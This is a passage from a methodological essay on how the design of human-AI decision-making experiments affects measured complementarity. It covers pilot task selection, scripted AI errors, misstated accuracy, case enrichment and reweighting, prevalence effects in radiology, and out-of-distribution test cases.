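Suppose that true human accuracy averages 75% across the candidate tasks, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a small pilot adds random error of the same size. The AI scores 84% on each task. Half of the variation in pilot scores is then random error, so a task on which pilot participants scored 84% will on average have a true human accuracy of 79.5%, halfway back to 75%. A researcher who chooses this task because the scores match will therefore get an expected gap of 4.5 points between the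 AI and people. At p = 0.70, with independent errors, this gap reduces the expected synergy from 5.4 points to 3.7.

If people are generally better than the AI, the same mistake can make complementarity appear where there is none. Suppose true human accuracy averages 90% across the tasks. A task on which pilot participants scored 84%, the same as the AI, will then have a true human accuracy of about 87%. In the main study, a team that ignored the AI would score about 87%, and a researcher who compared that with the pilot score would report a synergy of about 3 points.

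Selecting individual cases is even riskier, because so few people see each one. If five pilot participants try a case that 70% of people get right, there is a 16% chance that at most two of them succeed, which would make the case look hard for most people. An experimenter who collects such cases so that the AI can contribute something will find that many of them are easy for the next group.

If the AI always gives the same answers, its accuracy on the selected cases is known exactly and stays the same with new participants. But on new cases, its accuracy returns to its usual level.

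The remedy is to use the pilot only to choose the task, then measure people alone again in the main study, on the same cases and at the same time as the teams. When Bansal and colleagues did this with beer reviews, unaided accuracy was 87% in the pilot but 82% in the main study, so people went from 3 points ahead of the AI to 2 points behind. With roughly 50 people in the pilot and 100 in the main study, and individual scores that varied by about 9 points, chance differences in who was recruited would rarely produce a 5-point drop. The selection of reviews or the kind of worker may also have differed. Whatever caused the drop, it did not invalidate the result, because they could compare the teams' 89% with the new figure.

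Individual participants can also score well above or below the AI even when their average is about the same as the AI's. In the beer-review task, the AI's accuracy is 84%, while two participants about one standard deviation below and above the human average would score 73% and 91% on their own. If both settle 70% of disagreements with the AI correctly, their synergy is only 1.4 and 0.9 points, because their accuracy is so far from the AI's. A participant with an accuracy of 82% would gain 4.6 points. The average team accuracy can therefore exceed both the AI's accuracy and the average person's by a wide margin, even if many participants working with the AI barely outperform the better of the two working alone.

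### When to match and when to accept the gap

Matching people and the AI on accuracy is a legitimate way to show that complementarity is possible, as long as the researcher states how the match came about. It is also good for testing whether people can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because always following or always ignoring an equally accurate AI doesn't improve accuracy. For a claim about deployment, matching is legitimate only if the people and the AI in the real setting are about equally accurate.

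Comparisons between forms of advice need more care. Bansal and colleagues assume in a footnote that explanations that don't help when people and the AI are equally accurate are even less likely to help when they aren't. But their explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often. As the previous section showed, agreeing more often can make no difference when the AI is as accurate as the person and still help when it is much more accurate, which is how the earlier studies could find that explanations helped. The null result is solid evidence about advice from an AI that is roughly as accurate as its users, but much weaker evidence about advice from a more accurate one.

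Researchers who keep the accuracy gap face the opposite danger, because negative synergy can hide a real human contribution. In the earlier example, the human is 84% accurate, the AI is 95% accurate, and their errors are independent. Over 10,000 cases, the AI gets 500 wrong, and the human alone would get 420 of those right. If the person correctly settles 70% of the disagreements in which the human answer is right and 70% of those in which the AI is right, the team fixes 294 of the AI's errors, well over half. But the team also wrongly overrules the AI in 456 cases, so it gets 162 fewer answers right than the AI alone.

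Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish this situation from one in which the human has nothing to add. Like the benchmark in the first section, their test uses a formula to combine the two partners' independent answers. If the formula beats the AI but the people do not, people missed an opportunity to improve on the AI. If the formula also fails to beat the AI, the accuracy gap between the partners may be too wide or their errors too similar. The test works best when participants report their confidence with their first answer. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for complementarity: the partners' errors differ, and each partner is more often right when more confident. Researchers should fit the formula on one set of cases and test it on another, or it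 will fit chance patterns in the data.

A stricter benchmark is an imaginary judge who picks the better partner's answer in every case. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a team which only chooses between the two answers can never beat this judge. The judge's score is therefore a useful ceiling, but a poor test of whether people add anything. In the example, the judge would score 99.2%, compared with 95% for the AI and 93.4% for the team. Human knowledge could therefore add up to 4.2 points to the AI's score.

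Ferrario also describes earlier work by Donahue and colleagues, who divide cases into types and assume that on each type the team does no better than the better partner and no worse than the weaker one. Under that assumption, complementarity is impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type. A large gap in overall accuracy does not show that this condition holds, because an AI that is 95% accurate overall may still be worse than people on scans from an old machine or on reviews full of sarcasm. Researchers who find a loss should therefore compare the partners on each type of case before concluding that the human cannot help.

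## Setting the AI's accuracy by hand

Choosing tasks or weakening a model can bring people and the AI closer in accuracy, but experimenters still have to accept the model's answers. Many researchers avoid this by deciding for themselves when the AI is right. In the simplest version, they write its answers in advance. For example, in a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people looked at a photograph of a meal and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the meal's carbohydrate content. The simulated AI recognized the ingredient that mattered most in 75% of the photographs. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, an essay on deception in such experiments, quotes their reason for not training a model: "we wanted to have control over the type and prevalence of error".

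Other researchers decide at random which of the AI's answers are wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave simulated AI advice to lay people answering science questions and to doctors making diagnoses. For each question, they drew a confidence score between 50% and 95%, then made the AI's answer correct with that probability.

Experimenters can also start from a real model and alter its output. In a 2022 study of how people anchor on AI advice, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues trained a model, then reversed some of its answers in the main task. The model scored 66.5% on its test set, but according to Collins, the advice participants saw in that task was right 58.3% of the time.

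### Why researchers do this, and how often

Scripting the AI's answers saves the work of building a model and gives every participant the same number of errors to catch. If a real model is right 95% of the time, 30 cases drawn at random contain 1.5 errors on average. About one participant in five sees no errors at all, so researchers can't learn from those participants whether people catch the AI's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds that simulation lets researchers vary the AI's accuracy, types of error or style of explanation at will. It also warns that real models behave in complex ways, and that an unrealistic imitation can make the results invalid.

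Estimates of how often studies use simulated AI vary. Lai and colleagues list 11 papers with simulated AI in a survey of more than 80, or about one in eight. The classification of studies that accompanies *Taxonomy of Reliance on AI* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024) lists 9 out of 55, or about one in six. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the share is about a third. That review is small, and simulated AI may be more common in it because experiments on misplaced reliance need plenty of wrong advice. All three figures may be too low, because researchers do not always say clearly that their AI was simulated.

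### The same script in three tasks

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, used simulated AI to test whether people make better use of advice when they know where the AI tends to fail. They recruited 225 crowdworkers and gave each one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten kinds of landscape, or naming birds from ten species. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answers after reading that it was 90% accurate. A third group also saw a short description of the AI's weakness whenever a case was one of two types the AI tended to get wrong. For example, some participants read that the AI confused two species of woodpecker 80% of the time.

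Each participant judged 30 cases. The last column of the table shows how common each kind of case would be if the AI really were 90% accurate.

| Kind of case | Cases seen | AI right | Share of cases seen | Share if the AI were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 (95%) | 66.7% | 92.3% |
| First weak group | 5 | 2 (40%) | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 (20%) | 16.7% | 3.8% |
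| All | 30 | 22 (73.3%) | 100% | 100% |

The AI's experienced accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the cases a participant sees, was therefore 73.3% in every task. On fake reviews, unaided people scored 56%, so the AI was 17 points better than they were. On satellite images, they scored about 90%, so the same AI accuracy was about 17 points below theirs. On birds, people were also fairly good without help. Complementarity appeared only on birds, and only among participants who saw the descriptions, who beat unaided people by about 8 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 16).

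If the satellite AI had really been 90% accurate, it would have matched the people. The experimenters' choice of errors created the gap.

### What would change if the AI really were 90% accurate

To find the last column of the table, let w be the share of weak cases among all cases. The AI gets 95% of ordinary cases right and, if the two weak groups are equally common, 30% of weak ones. For it to be right 90% of the time overall,

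0.95(1 − w) + 0.30w = 0.90

This gives w = 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%, whereas weak cases made up 33% of the experiment. Cabrera and colleagues explain that a session with 90% accuracy and the same weak groups would have been too long. To include ten weak cases, they would have needed 120 ordinary ones. Since 30 cases took participants about 15 minutes, 130 would have taken more than an hour.

How much of the bird result would remain depends on participants' accuracy on each kind of case. Cabrera and colleagues plot these accuracies without printing the values, but report which differences were statistically significant. The AI's advice helped on ordinary birds, with or without descriptions. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the advice did worse than unaided people, and adding the descriptions removed this harm. On the other weak group, two species of wren, no condition was significantly better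 than another.

It is still possible to calculate how well the teams would have to do. Suppose a team falls x percentage points short of the AI on ordinary cases and beats it by y points on weak ones. Its lead over the AI is then

- in the experiment: 0.333y − 0.667x
- if the AI is 90% accurate: 0.077y − 0.923x

In the bird experiment, a gain of two points on weak cases makes up for a loss of one point on ordinary cases. With the more accurate AI that participants had read about, it takes a gain of 12 points. A team that got 70% of the weak cases right would beat the experiment's AI if it also got more than 75% of the ordinary cases right, but it would need more than 91.7% to beat the more accurate AI. Even a team that made no mistakes on weak cases would need 89.2%. Participants could have reached this level by following the AI closely on ordinary cases, but complementarity on the experiment's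 mix of cases does not show that they did.

On satellite images, the script may have masked complementarity. Overall accuracy was about the same in all three conditions, but on ordinary images, people with AI advice beat unaided people by about 5 points. If unaided people get about 90% of every kind of image right, people with advice would get about 95% of the ordinary images right, the same as the AI, and would still do far better than the AI on the images where the AI is weak. Because ordinary images make up 92.3% of cases, the team would score about 95% overall, compared with 90% for people or the AI alone.

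On fake reviews, a more accurate AI would make the teams fall further behind the AI. The teams with descriptions scored about 70%, roughly 3 points below the AI. They had scored about 20 points higher than unaided people on ordinary reviews but showed no measurable gain on the weak groups. At the same rates, the new mix would raise the teams' score to about 75%, but the AI would score 90%.

These calculations assume that people would treat each kind of case as they did in the experiment. But people might follow the AI more readily if it made fewer errors, which would help them on ordinary cases and harm them on weak ones.

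The descriptions complicate the comparison with the AI alone because they add information that its answers do not contain. A participant who knew nothing about birds could have followed the AI on ordinary cases and picked the other species of the pair whenever a description appeared. If the AI's errors in the weak groups were always swaps between the two species, as the descriptions suggest, this rule would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 birds right, or 86.7%. A program could apply the same rule without a human. A human-AI team that scores above 73.3% on birds therefore shows complementarity with the original AI, but the human may not have added any knowledge of birds. The rule would have worked equally well on fake reviews, which have only two possible answers, but participants scored about 70% on that task, so they did not follow it.

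### Which cases the AI gets wrong

An experimenter may set the AI to the right accuracy but put its errors on the wrong cases. Suppose that people and the AI each get 80 of 100 cases right. People get 98% of 60 easy cases right and 53% of the other 40. The table shows the synergy for different placements of the AI's 20 errors, again assuming Agreement and a 70% resolution rate.

| Where the AI's 20 errors fall | Errors on cases that people alone get right | Synergy |
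|---|---|---|
| All on easy cases | 19.6 | +7.8 |
| Spread at random | 16.0 | +6.4 |
| All on hard cases | 10.6 | +4.2 |

Moving the AI's errors to easy cases nearly doubles the synergy, even though the human and the AI are each exactly as accurate as before. The real difference is probably larger, because people are more likely to notice an error on an easy case.

The coin-toss method of Srinivasan and Thomason spreads errors at random, so the AI is no more likely to err on questions that confuse people than on other questions. As the previous section described, real models often fail on some of the same cases as people, so random errors tend to exaggerate complementarity.

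People also find some patterns of error easier to learn than others. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) by varying the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. According to Cabrera and colleagues' summary, people worked best with an AI when this boundary was simple and predictable. Scripted AIs often have such boundaries because a rule like "fail on reviews with more than three exclamation marks" is easy to write. If a real model's errors are more scattered, people will learn when to overrule the scripted AI more easily than they would with the real model.

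### Errors that a person would find plausible

When experimenters choose wrong answers by hand, they tend to choose ones that make sense to them. In *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) asked ten design students to act as an image-recognition system in a smart kitchen. The students watched a video of someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls and decided what the system would recognize for each one. They could give the correct answer, mistake the ingredient for a similar one (sugar for salt), or make a "wild" error (sugar for a carrot). They could also pick out the wrong object or fail to recognize anything.

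The students mostly chose similar ingredients and rarely made wild errors. One student said it would be strange not to recognize something when she already knew what it was. They also assumed that the system would have difficulty with the same things they did. They got coconut oil, which some of them did not know well, wrong 85% of the time, compared with about 32% for the other ingredients. All the students had worked with machine learning before. This was a small pilot with students from one field, so the percentages may not apply to experienced researchers. However, researchers who write scripts face the same temptation.

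Both habits tend to hide complementarity. Participants will struggle to notice mistakes that look reasonable, and they cannot correct the AI when it fails on ingredients they do not know. A real model may also make absurd mistakes that anyone would catch, so a script without them removes some of the easiest ways for a person to contribute. Filling a script with absurd errors so that participants have something to find tends to create complementarity instead.

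Some simulations contain no errors. Jansen and Colombo cite a review that found only 3.7% of Wizard of Oz studies in human-robot interaction included deliberate errors. A flawless AI may be useful for testing whether people like a design, but it makes complementarity impossible because no team can be more than 100% accurate.

### Confidence that is too helpful

The students also gave the system higher confidence scores when they made its answer right than when they made it wrong. A real model can be highly confident in a wrong answer. If the scripted confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than a real model's would, participants can do better on the task just by using the confidence scores.

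Srinivasan and Thomason built one version of their AI so that its confidence always equalled its chance of being right. Their lay participants answered 67% of the science questions correctly on their own. A participant with that accuracy could follow the AI whenever it showed more than 67% confidence and otherwise keep her own answer. If her errors were unrelated to the AI's, she would score about 76%, roughly 3 points more than the AI would average by itself, and so would show complementarity without judging whether any of the AI's answers made sense.

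A second version of the AI was overconfident. When it showed 95% confidence, it was right only about 80% of the time. But the two versions also differed in overall accuracy. On the questions that participants saw, the first was right 71% of the time and the second 64%. Lay people, at 67%, were less accurate than the first AI and more accurate than the second. Any difference in synergy could come from the misleading confidence, the change in the accuracy gap between people and the AI, or both. To isolate the effect of confidence, an experimenter should keep every answer the same and change only the confidence shown with it.

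### When the stated accuracy is false

In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, participants read that the AI was 90% accurate but saw it get only 22 of 30 cases (73.3%) right. An AI that was really 90% accurate would make eight or more errors in 30 random cases less than 1% of the time.

Telling participants a false accuracy for the AI can turn a sensible strategy into a bad one. Suppose a person is 80% accurate and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. When exactly one of them is right, it is the AI in 69% of cases if the AI is 90% accurate, but in only 41% if it is 73.3% accurate. Always following the AI is therefore better than always ignoring it in the first case and worse in the second. A participant who believes the AI is 90% accurate and always follows it would drop from 80% to 73.3% accuracy if the true figure is 73.3%. The experiment would appear to show that people rely too much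 on AI, even though the participant's strategy was sensible given the stated accuracy.

Overstating the AI's accuracy tends to hide complementarity by encouraging people to accept wrong advice. Understating it can have the same effect, because people may reject good advice.

Participants could correct for the false figure by watching how the AI performs. In 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach published a study of how people respond to an AI's stated and observed accuracy. Cabrera and colleagues report that people in the study agreed with the AI slightly less often when its observed accuracy was lower. If the adjustment is usually this small, people will follow a scripted AI almost as often as a more accurate one, and its extra errors will lower their scores.

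The false accuracy figure probably made the experiment overstate how much descriptions help. Cabrera and colleagues argue that the figure should not affect their comparison between advice with and without descriptions, because both groups read the same figure and saw the same number of errors. But the groups may have interpreted those errors differently. Participants with descriptions could attribute most of the errors to known weak spots and keep trusting the AI elsewhere, while the others saw only an AI that failed more often than stated. Cabrera and colleagues themselves suggest that the descriptions made the AI seem more reliable on ordinary cases. If the stated accuracy had been true, participants would have lost less trust in the AI, so descriptions would have had less to restore.

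In their anchoring study, Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose the practice cases so that this was true during practice. The model's accuracy was 70.8% on the full set from which they drew those cases, and lower on the test set. They defended the difference as realistic, since a model's accuracy can fall on new kinds of cases. Collins objects that participants had good reasons to trust the AI, so their reliance on it was not clearly a bias. The design can show how people cope when an AI becomes less reliable without warning, but not whether they trust AI too much when they have accurate information about it.

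False statements can also affect later experiments. Experimental economists generally forbid deception, partly because people who expect it behave differently. Collins worries that crowdworkers who take part in many studies and later learn that the AI was fake will stop believing researchers. If they then ignore good advice, they will miss gains that ordinary users would achieve. He points out that these studies' conclusions depend on participants responding to a fake AI as they would to a real one, which researchers rarely check.

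### Testing several accuracy levels with real errors

A single preset accuracy can determine the result before anyone takes part. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) studied how guidance affects people's judgements of whether faces are real or computer-generated. Their 295 participants judged 80 faces with guidance that was right only half the time. With two possible answers, this is no better than a coin toss, so following the guidance cannot help anyone who does better than chance unaided. The design can therefore test who is most easily misled, but not whether useful advice would have helped them. Pearson and colleagues found that people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling the faces apart when the guidance was labelled as coming from AI.

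A better method is to run a real model on a large collection of cases and save its answers and confidence scores. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The experimenter can then build sets of 30 cases in which the AI is right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time by drawing nine, six or three cases from its 100 errors and the rest from its correct answers. Participants who see the same accuracy level get the same number of errors, as with a script, but every error is one the model actually made, shown with its original confidence score. The experimenter can also tell participants the true accuracy of their set.

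Randomly assigning participants to these sets shows how synergy changes with accuracy. If synergy is positive at 70% and 80% but disappears at 90%, the result does not support pairing people with a model that is 90% accurate. Sets with more of the model's errors may be harder for people, so each set needs its own group of unaided participants. The method also assumes that a less accurate AI makes more of the same kinds of error. To find out how people would work with a different model, researchers need to use that model's answers.

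Avoiding the cost of building an AI is now a weaker reason to script its advice, because language models can give advice on many tasks. Srinivasan and Thomason used simulated AI to test whether adapting the advice to people's trust in it can reduce misplaced reliance, and they report that their findings held when they repeated the test with a real language model. Repeating a test this way is a useful check when a script is the only practical way to show participants enough errors.

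## Choosing which cases participants see

Even with a real task and a real model, an experimenter can change the result by choosing which cases participants see. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 lay people to decide whether each of 15 photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or something benign. Participants gave a first answer, saw an image classifier's verdict, then gave a final answer. The paper lists the accuracy of the people, the AI and the team on every photograph, so readers can work out what the result would have been with only some of the photographs.

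| Photographs | Human | AI | Team | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 52.9% | 80.0% | 66.8% | −13.2 |
| Cases 1, 2, 3, 8 and 11 | 78.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Cases 6, 9, 12, 14 and 15 | 20.4% | 80.0% | 45.6% | −34.4 |
| The nine that at least half the people got right at first | 71.6% | 77.8% | 77.6% | −0.2 |

The two sets of five photographs come from a deliberate search for the best and worst results, made for this demonstration. Cao and colleagues reported the full set. The AI gets four out of five right in both sets, so a reader who checked only its accuracy would notice nothing odd. Only 18 of the 1,485 ways to pick five of these photographs so that the AI gets exactly one wrong show complementarity, so a random draw would rarely produce it.

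The last row is more worrying because a researcher could choose its rule in good faith, to keep the task from being too hard. Dropping the photographs that most lay people misjudge removes almost the whole loss, even though the rule isn't based on the team's accuracy. The AI was right on five of the six dropped photographs, and many participants rejected its advice on them.

All 18 favourable sets include case 2, a melanoma that the AI called benign with 94% confidence. Before seeing the AI's advice, 86% of participants recognized it as cancer, but only 46% did afterwards. The advice did more harm here than on almost any other photograph, yet the team's 46% counts as a large lead because the AI scored zero on this case. On the other four photographs in the favourable set, the team did worse than the AI.

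The favourable set also has a higher share of melanomas, 60% compared with 20% in the full set, because all three melanomas among the 15 photographs are in this set of five. (The table lists case 3 as benign, but the paper's count of correct answers on melanomas adds up only if case 3 is the third melanoma.)

### Adding rare cases on purpose

Researchers often change the mix of cases openly and for good reasons. An enriched sample has a larger share of some kind of case than the deployment setting does. Enrichment is hard to avoid when the prevalence, the share of positive cases, is very low. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, put it at about 0.3% in routine mammography. At that rate, 200 mammograms drawn at random would contain 0.6 cancers on average, and more than half of such sets would contain none. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008),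 in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, combined 30 mammograms from women with cancer and 170 from women without. At a prevalence of 0.3%, each reader would have had to read about 10,000 mammograms to see 30 cancers.

Experimenters include extra AI errors in their samples for the same reason, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their weak groups. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can affect the result. Its 26 participants either judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or guessed a person's profession from an online biography. On data kept out of training, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. But each participant saw ten cases that the AI got right and six that it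 got wrong, so the AI's accuracy on the cases they saw was 62.5%.

Chen and colleagues wanted enough errors to study how people come to follow bad advice. They oversampled a good model's errors instead of using a worse model because nobody would accept the worse model's errors and explanations in a real decision aid. This reason is sound, but the oversampling also lowered the AI's accuracy in the study to almost exactly that of unaided participants, who scored 61.1% on incomes and 60.0% on biographies.

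For half the cases, participants saw an explanation showing how much each feature, such as a person's age or a word in the biography, counted towards the AI's answer. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's answer and the right answer for each. When shown similar cases, they scored about 71% on both tasks, nearly 9 points above the AI. Chen and colleagues report this as complementarity but describe their statistics as exploratory because the sample was small.

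### Reweighting the results to the real mix

Researchers who know how common each kind of case is in deployment can undo the enrichment by arithmetic, as with Cabrera and colleagues' weak groups. They weight the accuracy in each group of cases by that group's share in deployment:

accuracy in deployment = share of group 1 × accuracy in group 1 + share of group 2 × accuracy in group 2 + …

They do this separately for the human, the AI and the team, then calculate synergy from the three new figures.

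For the study by Chen and colleagues, the groups are the cases that the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. With similar cases on screen, participants judging incomes were right in 59 of 65 judgements (90.8%) where the AI was right, and in 15 of 39 (38.5%) where it was wrong. If the AI is right 80.8% of the time, the team's accuracy becomes

0.808 × 90.8% + 0.192 × 38.5% = 80.7%

The next table gives the same calculation for both tasks and both kinds of explanation.

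| Task and explanation | Team, cases shown | Synergy, cases shown | Team, reweighted | Synergy, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, similar cases | 71.2% | +8.7 | 80.7% | −0.1 |
| Income, feature weights | 60.6% | −1.9 | 73.1% | −7.7 |
| Biography, similar cases | 71.2% | +8.7 | 75.8% | +0.4 |
| Biography, feature weights | 64.4% | +1.9 | 73.0% | −2.4 |

The teams become more accurate, but the complementarity almost disappears because the AI's accuracy rises more than theirs. Similar cases still work better than feature weights as explanations on both tasks, although the advantage shrinks from 10.6 to 7.7 points on incomes and from 6.7 to 2.8 on biographies. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can complement an AI that errs as often as this one did, and gives some support to showing similar cases. It does not suggest that people would improve on these two models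 in ordinary use.

Enriching the sample with positive cases requires the same correction, usually with positive and negative cases as the groups. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases correctly identified, and specificity is the share of negative cases correctly identified. In an invented example, the human has 82% sensitivity and 78% specificity, the AI has 70% and 90%, and the team has 85% and 87%.

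| Share of cases that are positive | Human | AI | Team | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | +6.0 |
| 20% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 86.6% | +0.6 |
| 5% | 78.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% | −2.1 |
| 1% | 78.0% | 89.8% | 87.0% | −2.8 |

Compared with the AI, the team gains 15 points on positive cases and loses 3 on negative ones, so it outperforms the AI overall only if more than one case in six is positive. Synergy peaks when exactly half the cases are positive, a common mix in laboratory studies. Beyond that point, the human outperforms the AI, and the team's lead over the human shrinks.

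The negative synergy at 5% prevalence isn't enough to decide whether the hospital or airport should drop the human. Among 10,000 cases, 500 are positive. The team finds 425 of them, the human alone 410 and the AI alone 350. Compared with the AI, the team finds 75 more positives but raises 285 more false alarms, or 3.8 for each extra positive. A missed cancer and a needless follow-up count equally in accuracy, but anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than four false alarms should prefer the team to the AI. Researchers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for the human, the AI and the team, so that readers can apply their own prevalence and decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

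The correction also assumes that the positive cases in the study are as hard as those in deployment, which may not be true of fractures from a teaching collection.

### People search differently when targets are rare

Experiments on visual search contradict a further assumption, that people do equally well on each kind of case however often it appears. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes one in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the threats when 20 appeared among 40 bags, but about 40% when 20 of the same kinds appeared among 1,000 bags.

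Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to experts at work. They selected 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, and slipped them under fictitious names into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They did this over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists who had agreed to take part, and none of them reported spotting an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in the laboratory over about three hours.

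| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among healthy women | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers is too large for that. The clinic readers missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The clinic readers missed these cancers even though the images carried marks from a computer-aided detection program.

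These figures show that reweighting can mispredict performance in the clinic even when the prevalence is correct. A researcher who reweighted the laboratory results to the clinic's prevalence of 1% would expect radiologists to find 88% of cancers and to be right on about 73% of all cases. In the clinic, they found 70% of cancers and were right on about 80% of all cases.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there. They concede that a comparison in which only prevalence changes is impossible. Radiologists would notice if cancers rose to even 10% of their clinical cases, and researchers cannot ask them to read thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory.

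They favor a criterion shift as the explanation. When targets are rare, people become less willing to call a doubtful image positive, so they raise fewer false alarms and miss more targets. People may also stop searching sooner. Earlier laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues fits a criterion shift, because prevalence did not change how well radiologists could tell diseased from healthy images overall. On that view, readers in the clinic can tell the images apart as well as readers in the laboratory, but they use a different threshold for calling an image positive.

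Another study by Gur's group complicates this. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Both sets contained extra cancers. In deciding which women to recall for further tests, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another.

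Evans and colleagues found the reverse. Their readers detected 18 percentage points more cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, with a rise of 7 points in false alarms. The way researchers assembled the cases may explain part of the conflict. If most of the cancers in the 2008 set were known because clinical readers had caught them, the comparison favored the clinic. Evans and colleagues avoided this bias by having radiologists read every case afresh in both settings. Because the results conflict, no standard correction can turn laboratory scores into clinical ones.

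The problem is worse for human-AI teams because prevalence also changes how reliable the AI's advice is. In the invented example, the AI's positive calls are right 87.5% of the time when half the cases are positive, but only 27% of the time when 5% are. Someone who works with the program for months at the lower prevalence will learn that most of its alarms are false and may start to dismiss them. The program doesn't adapt, so its sensitivity stays at 70% in both settings. Rare targets make people miss more on their own, which gives the AI more to contribute, but they also make its alarms easier to ignore. A laboratory set that is half positive can't show which effect is stronger.

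Inserting known cases gradually would answer this. Evans and colleagues suggest it as a routine way to audit radiologists. A hospital could also use it to measure synergy by showing the AI's advice on a random half of the inserted cases and running the AI alone on all of them. The method is slow, since nine months yielded only 100 readings. When each case takes seconds, as with the luggage images, a laboratory study with fewer targets is a faster compromise.

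### Cases unlike those the AI learned from

Developers usually split a data set at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. Experimenters then show participants cases from this test set. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that the AI performs best under these conditions, which leaves people little to add. In deployment, a model may be given cases that differ from its training data (out-of-distribution cases). People may be better than the AI at noticing when a pattern it has learned no longer applies.

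To test this, Liu and colleagues withheld part of each data set from training. For two tasks about crime, they trained the model only on defendants aged at least 25 in one task and 26 in the other, and treated younger ones as unfamiliar. For a third task, guessing a profession from a biography, they trained it on longer texts and treated short ones as unfamiliar. Each crowdworker judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The next table shows how people without AI compared with the model.

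| Task | Human, familiar | AI, familiar | Human, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a released defendant break the terms before trial? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Which of five professions? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, which received different kinds of help during training and testing. On familiar cases, every group did worse than the AI on every task. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller in nearly every comparison. In the crime tasks, the groups and the AI scored about the same on these cases. A few groups scored slightly higher than the AI, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On biographies, every group still did clearly worse than the AI.

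The deficit can shrink without better teamwork. One of the six groups never saw the AI. In the pretrial task, this group went from 7.5 points behind the AI to 0.9 points ahead because the AI's accuracy fell by 13.4 points and their own by 5. Liu and colleagues make the same point and look for further evidence in how often people agreed with the AI. In both crime tasks, but not with biographies, people were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong answers on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

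The size of the effect is also partly due to the design. Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible, then drew five random samples and used the one with the largest drop. This is a good way to test whether people behave differently when the AI faces cases it handles poorly, but it gives little indication of how far accuracy would fall in a typical deployment. In the crime tasks, half the test cases had each outcome, so a coin toss would score 50%, and a team that only matches an AI scoring 55% is doing little better than chance.

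The practical effect of unfamiliar cases depends on how common they are, so the reweighting formula applies here too. In the pretrial task, unaided people would match the AI overall only if about 89% of defendants were from the unfamiliar age group. An experimenter who shows equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar cases should report the results for each separately, because the average is for a setting where half the cases are unfamiliar, and few developers would knowingly deploy a model in such a setting.

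The same study shows how cases can drop out before anyone considers the mix of cases. Its pretrial data include only defendants whom a court had released, since nobody can know whether a detained person would have broken the terms of release. The defendants who worried judges most are therefore missing. To protect privacy, Liu and colleagues also kept only defendants who shared all their recorded features with at least two others. This removes unusual people, in whose cases a human might have noticed something that the model had not learned. There were good reasons for both exclusions, but a claim about a court would have to account for them.

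### How much a small set of cases can tell

Even a perfectly random draw leaves uncertainty about whether another draw would give the same result. If someone's true accuracy is p and they judge n random cases, the standard error of their score, which is its typical distance from p, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

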